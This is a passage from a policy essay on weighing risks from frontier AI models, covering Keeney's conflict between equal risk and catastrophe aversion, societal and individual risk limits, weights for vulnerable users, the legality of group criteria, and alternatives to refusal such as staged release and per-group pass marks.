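Frontier developers' frameworks prioritize avoiding catastrophes. A mathematical result that decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) suggests that this priority can conflict with spreading risk equally.

Keeney started from the idea that, other things being equal, people may prefer a more even distribution of risk. He showed that the usual indicators, such as average risk per person and expected deaths, do not promote this. He also defined one risk as more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but a smaller chance of a larger loss. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a one in a million chance of a million deaths, which is more catastrophic than one certain death.

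Stefánsson illustrates the conflict with the only two doctors in a remote village, Ann and Bob. Under one option, Ann dies for certain. Under the other, Ann and Bob each have an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Splitting the risk is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that the village loses both doctors.

The algebra is short. Call the two people's risks p and q, and let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the value society places on no deaths, one death and two deaths. If the risks are independent, both people die with probability p × q, and the expected value is:

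(1 − p − q) × u(0) + (p + q) × u(1) + p × q × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

Moving risk from one person to the other keeps p + q the same, so only the last term changes. The product p × q is largest when the two risks are equal. For someone who prefers equal risks, the expression in square brackets must therefore be positive, which means that u(0) + u(2) is greater than 2u(1). That person would also choose a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths over one certain death. Keeney called this being risk prone, and it is the opposite of avoiding catastrophes. When total risk is fixed and individual risks are independent, nobody can consistently prefer both equal risks and avoiding catastrophes.

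A developer that cared only about avoiding catastrophes would therefore have reason to prefer that risk fall on a few people instead of many. That seems a poor principle for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But the conflict is tiny in cases like the chatbot's. Spreading the 199 expected deaths evenly over all 100 million users would raise the variance of the yearly death toll only from 198.99 to 199.00. The chance of an unusually deadly year would barely change, because the deaths are independent and each person's risk is small.

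Catastrophes come mostly from shared causes. Suppose each of a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. If the risks are independent, about 100 people will die. If the risk comes from a single event that would kill all of them, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a million people die, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths and the individual risk are the same in both cases, so neither an aggregate measure nor a cap on individual risk can distinguish them.

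Many safety regulators set two kinds of limit. Individual limits protect each person, and societal limits restrict how often a single event may kill many people at once. A common form of societal limit requires the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths to stay below C ÷ N^k, where C is a constant. If k is 1, the limit for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths is a tenth of the limit for those with 100 or more. If k is 2, it is a hundredth, which gives extra weight to catastrophes. AI developers' capability thresholds are meant to work somewhat like a societal limit, but their frameworks have no equivalent of the individual limit. Developers could add one without relaxing their rules on weapons or cyberattacks.

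Keeney's conflict can also disappear if the risks depend on each other. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies, each has a 50% chance of dying and the village never loses both. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that Keeney's proof assumes independence, and extend the analysis to correlated risks. The coin toss still produces unequal outcomes, since one doctor lives and the other dies. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, which Keeney wrote with Robert Winkler, distinguishes equal chances beforehand from equal outcomes afterward. A decision-maker may care about both.

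It isn't clear that the public wants extra protection against catastrophes. An early survey, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton and colleagues, 1982), suggested that most people would rather avoid a catastrophe than spread risk equally. But in 13 of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich collected, people preferred a gamble on a large loss to a smaller certain one, and only three results showed aversion to catastrophe. The questions were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the answers depended heavily on wording. In one experiment, 72% of people chose the safe option when the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when they described the same outcomes as deaths. These surveys are weak evidence for any particular weight on catastrophe or vulnerability.

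### Should catastrophe come first?

Catastrophic risks affect everyone, including the most vulnerable. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of enabling a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's 8 billion people. That is 80,000 expected deaths a year, about 400 times the 199 expected from the chatbot. Tripling the weight on vulnerable users would still leave the pandemic risk far larger. Poor and sick people would probably also die at higher rates in a pandemic, so giving their deaths more weight would make preventing one more important too.

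A cap on individual risk could not replace catastrophe thresholds. If the cap were 1 in 100,000 a year, a regulator that used only the cap would accept a pandemic risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for each person.

The two risks would be equal if the chance of the pandemic were about 1 in 4 million a year, but nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 4 million for an event that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of frontier AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds and basing release decisions mainly on those thresholds.

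The case for putting catastrophe first is strong when a developer has to choose between preventing it and preventing harm to a small group, but often the developer doesn't have to choose. The people who improve a chatbot's answers about eating disorders are mostly not the people who test for bioweapons knowledge, and a safer answer about fasting doesn't make a pandemic more likely. Weights are a poor way to compare these two kinds of risk, but they are more useful for comparing ordinary harms, where the estimates are closer in size and the same team has to decide which one to fix.

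### Who chooses the weight

Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that economists have no objective way to compare one person's well-being with another's. Every method of estimating weights requires strong assumptions, so someone has to choose the weights by judgment. Hammitt also finds that older people would probably get smaller weights than younger people with the same income, partly because they have fewer years left to live. A developer that adopted such weights could give less protection to older users, who were more likely in the donated ChatGPT histories to have conditions that made ordinary advice risky.

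Leaving the weights out is also a judgment, because it gives everyone a weight of 1. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 reflects this by calling ordinary estimates "traditionally weighted". Still, a weight of 1 is familiar and applies to any group, and a developer can't adjust it to get the answer it wants. Income weights also need data on who bears each cost, and *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) identifies data and modeling problems with the approach.

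An assessor can avoid choosing a weight by reporting the one at which the decision would change. The more direct chatbot would prevent 59.4 deaths among ordinary users and cause 30 among vulnerable ones, so that weight is about 2 (59.4 ÷ 30). The board would reject the chatbot only if it thought a vulnerable person's death should count more than about twice as much as an ordinary user's. It can then debate that one number, and outsiders can see which side it took.

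Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, because companies have an incentive to excuse whatever risk they find. Developers already make this choice every time they release a model, usually without stating it.

### Counting benefits as well as harms

A cap or a weight on harm can cut vulnerable people off from help. Suppose the chatbot causes 100 deaths a year in the vulnerable group but prevents 150, for example by persuading people to see a doctor sooner. Blocking these users would lead to 50 more deaths a year. An assessor who gave the harms alone a weight of 3 would compare 300 with 150 and block them. Applying the weight to the prevented deaths as well gives 300 against 450, so the chatbot should stay available.

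Caps on pollution avoid this problem because the people at risk usually gain little from the plant. Keeney's 1980 paper *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* describes the typical case, in which a small group bears a project's risk and a different group receives the benefits. The neighbors of xAI's turbines and tenants screened by a landlord are in that position, so a cap is a reasonable way to protect them. A chatbot's users are at risk from the same product that helps them, so a limit on harm alone could leave them worse off.

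Nobody observes the deaths a chatbot prevents, so a developer reporting net figures could claim a large number and use it to excuse almost any harm. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated the benefits of an industry from its revenue. For chatbots, revenue would understate what poor users gain, because many of them pay nothing. It might be better to require evidence of benefits for the same group that bears the harm, from trials that compare people with and without the chatbot.

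### Whether the law allows group criteria

In the United States, a criterion based on race would be the hardest to defend. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and since 1991 federal law has barred employers from using different cutoff scores for different races on hiring tests. A regulator that set stricter safety limits for one race could expect a lawsuit, and so could a company that gave users different versions of a product by race.

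Measuring results for each group is not the same as treating people differently. A developer can test one model on many groups and improve it for everyone if it fails any of them. American hiring law already relies on comparisons between groups to find discrimination. Criteria based on circumstances, such as having no savings, are easier to defend than criteria based on identity. California's burden score takes this approach and has no indicator for race.

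A person's circumstances can still overlap with protected traits. Disability is a protected trait in many countries, so a chatbot that refused to discuss exercise with disabled users could be discriminating even if its developer meant to protect them. Answering with extra care carries much less legal risk than refusing.

### Responses short of refusal

A developer that finds a high risk in one group has options besides cancelling the release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could require the developer to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests with outside evaluators. The regulator might then have the power to veto the release. Other responses change who gets the model, how it behaves or what it must achieve.

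Staged release gives a model to a small number of people first, which works well for finding common problems but badly for finding rare deaths. If the developer in the invented case started with a million randomly chosen users, about 10,000 would be vulnerable, and it could expect one death a year among them. A three-month test would most likely pass without a death. The developer would do better to look for dangerous answers, which are far more common. If one death follows every 1,000 dangerous answers, the vulnerable users would receive about 1,000 such answers in a year, or 250 in three months.

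The early users in a staged release have to include enough vulnerable people, ideally in places where staff can step in, such as a clinic or a legal aid office. Developers often start with paying customers or software engineers, who may have few of the relevant problems. If vulnerable users come last, they avoid the early mistakes but wait longest for the benefits, and the developer learns nothing about them until the end.

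Safer defaults change the chatbot for everyone, so the developer doesn't have to identify who is vulnerable. Suppose the chatbot asked one question before giving advice about fasting or debt, and this halved the risk to vulnerable users and cut other users' risk by 10%. The change would prevent about 60 deaths a year. Suppose instead that the developer used a detector to find vulnerable users and protect only them. If the detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, and the protection halved the risk to everyone flagged, it would prevent about 47 deaths a year. It would also flag nearly 5 million people by mistake and raise the objections about privacy and paternalism that apply to any system that labels people as vulnerable.

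Separate pass marks require a model to be good enough for each group, whatever its average score. In the earlier example, a chatbot's average score rose while its advice became highly dangerous for one user in ten. Both versions would have failed if every group had needed a score of at least 4 out of 7.

Each group needs enough test conversations for a meaningful result. If 1% of the answers to a group are dangerous, 300 conversations will include at least one dangerous answer about 95% of the time. A random sample of users would need 30,000 conversations to include 300 with a group that makes up 1% of users, so the developer has to recruit people from that group or simulate them. Simulated users are cheaper, but they may not behave like real ones, and AI judges have their own biases.

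Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of failing a model that is good enough, a model that is good enough for all 20 groups will fail at least one test 64% of the time. Developers could retest the model on new and larger samples from the groups for which it failed. They should set the number of retests in advance, since a developer that keeps retesting a model will eventually get a pass.

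A developer's response to a failure should depend on what the affected users would have instead. If a model fails only on advice to people with eating disorders, the developer could hold back its personalized diet plans and release the rest. If the older version is even worse for these people, the developer should not keep them on it. The developer could then release the new model with a public deadline for meeting the pass mark, and withdraw the diet plans if the model missed the deadline.
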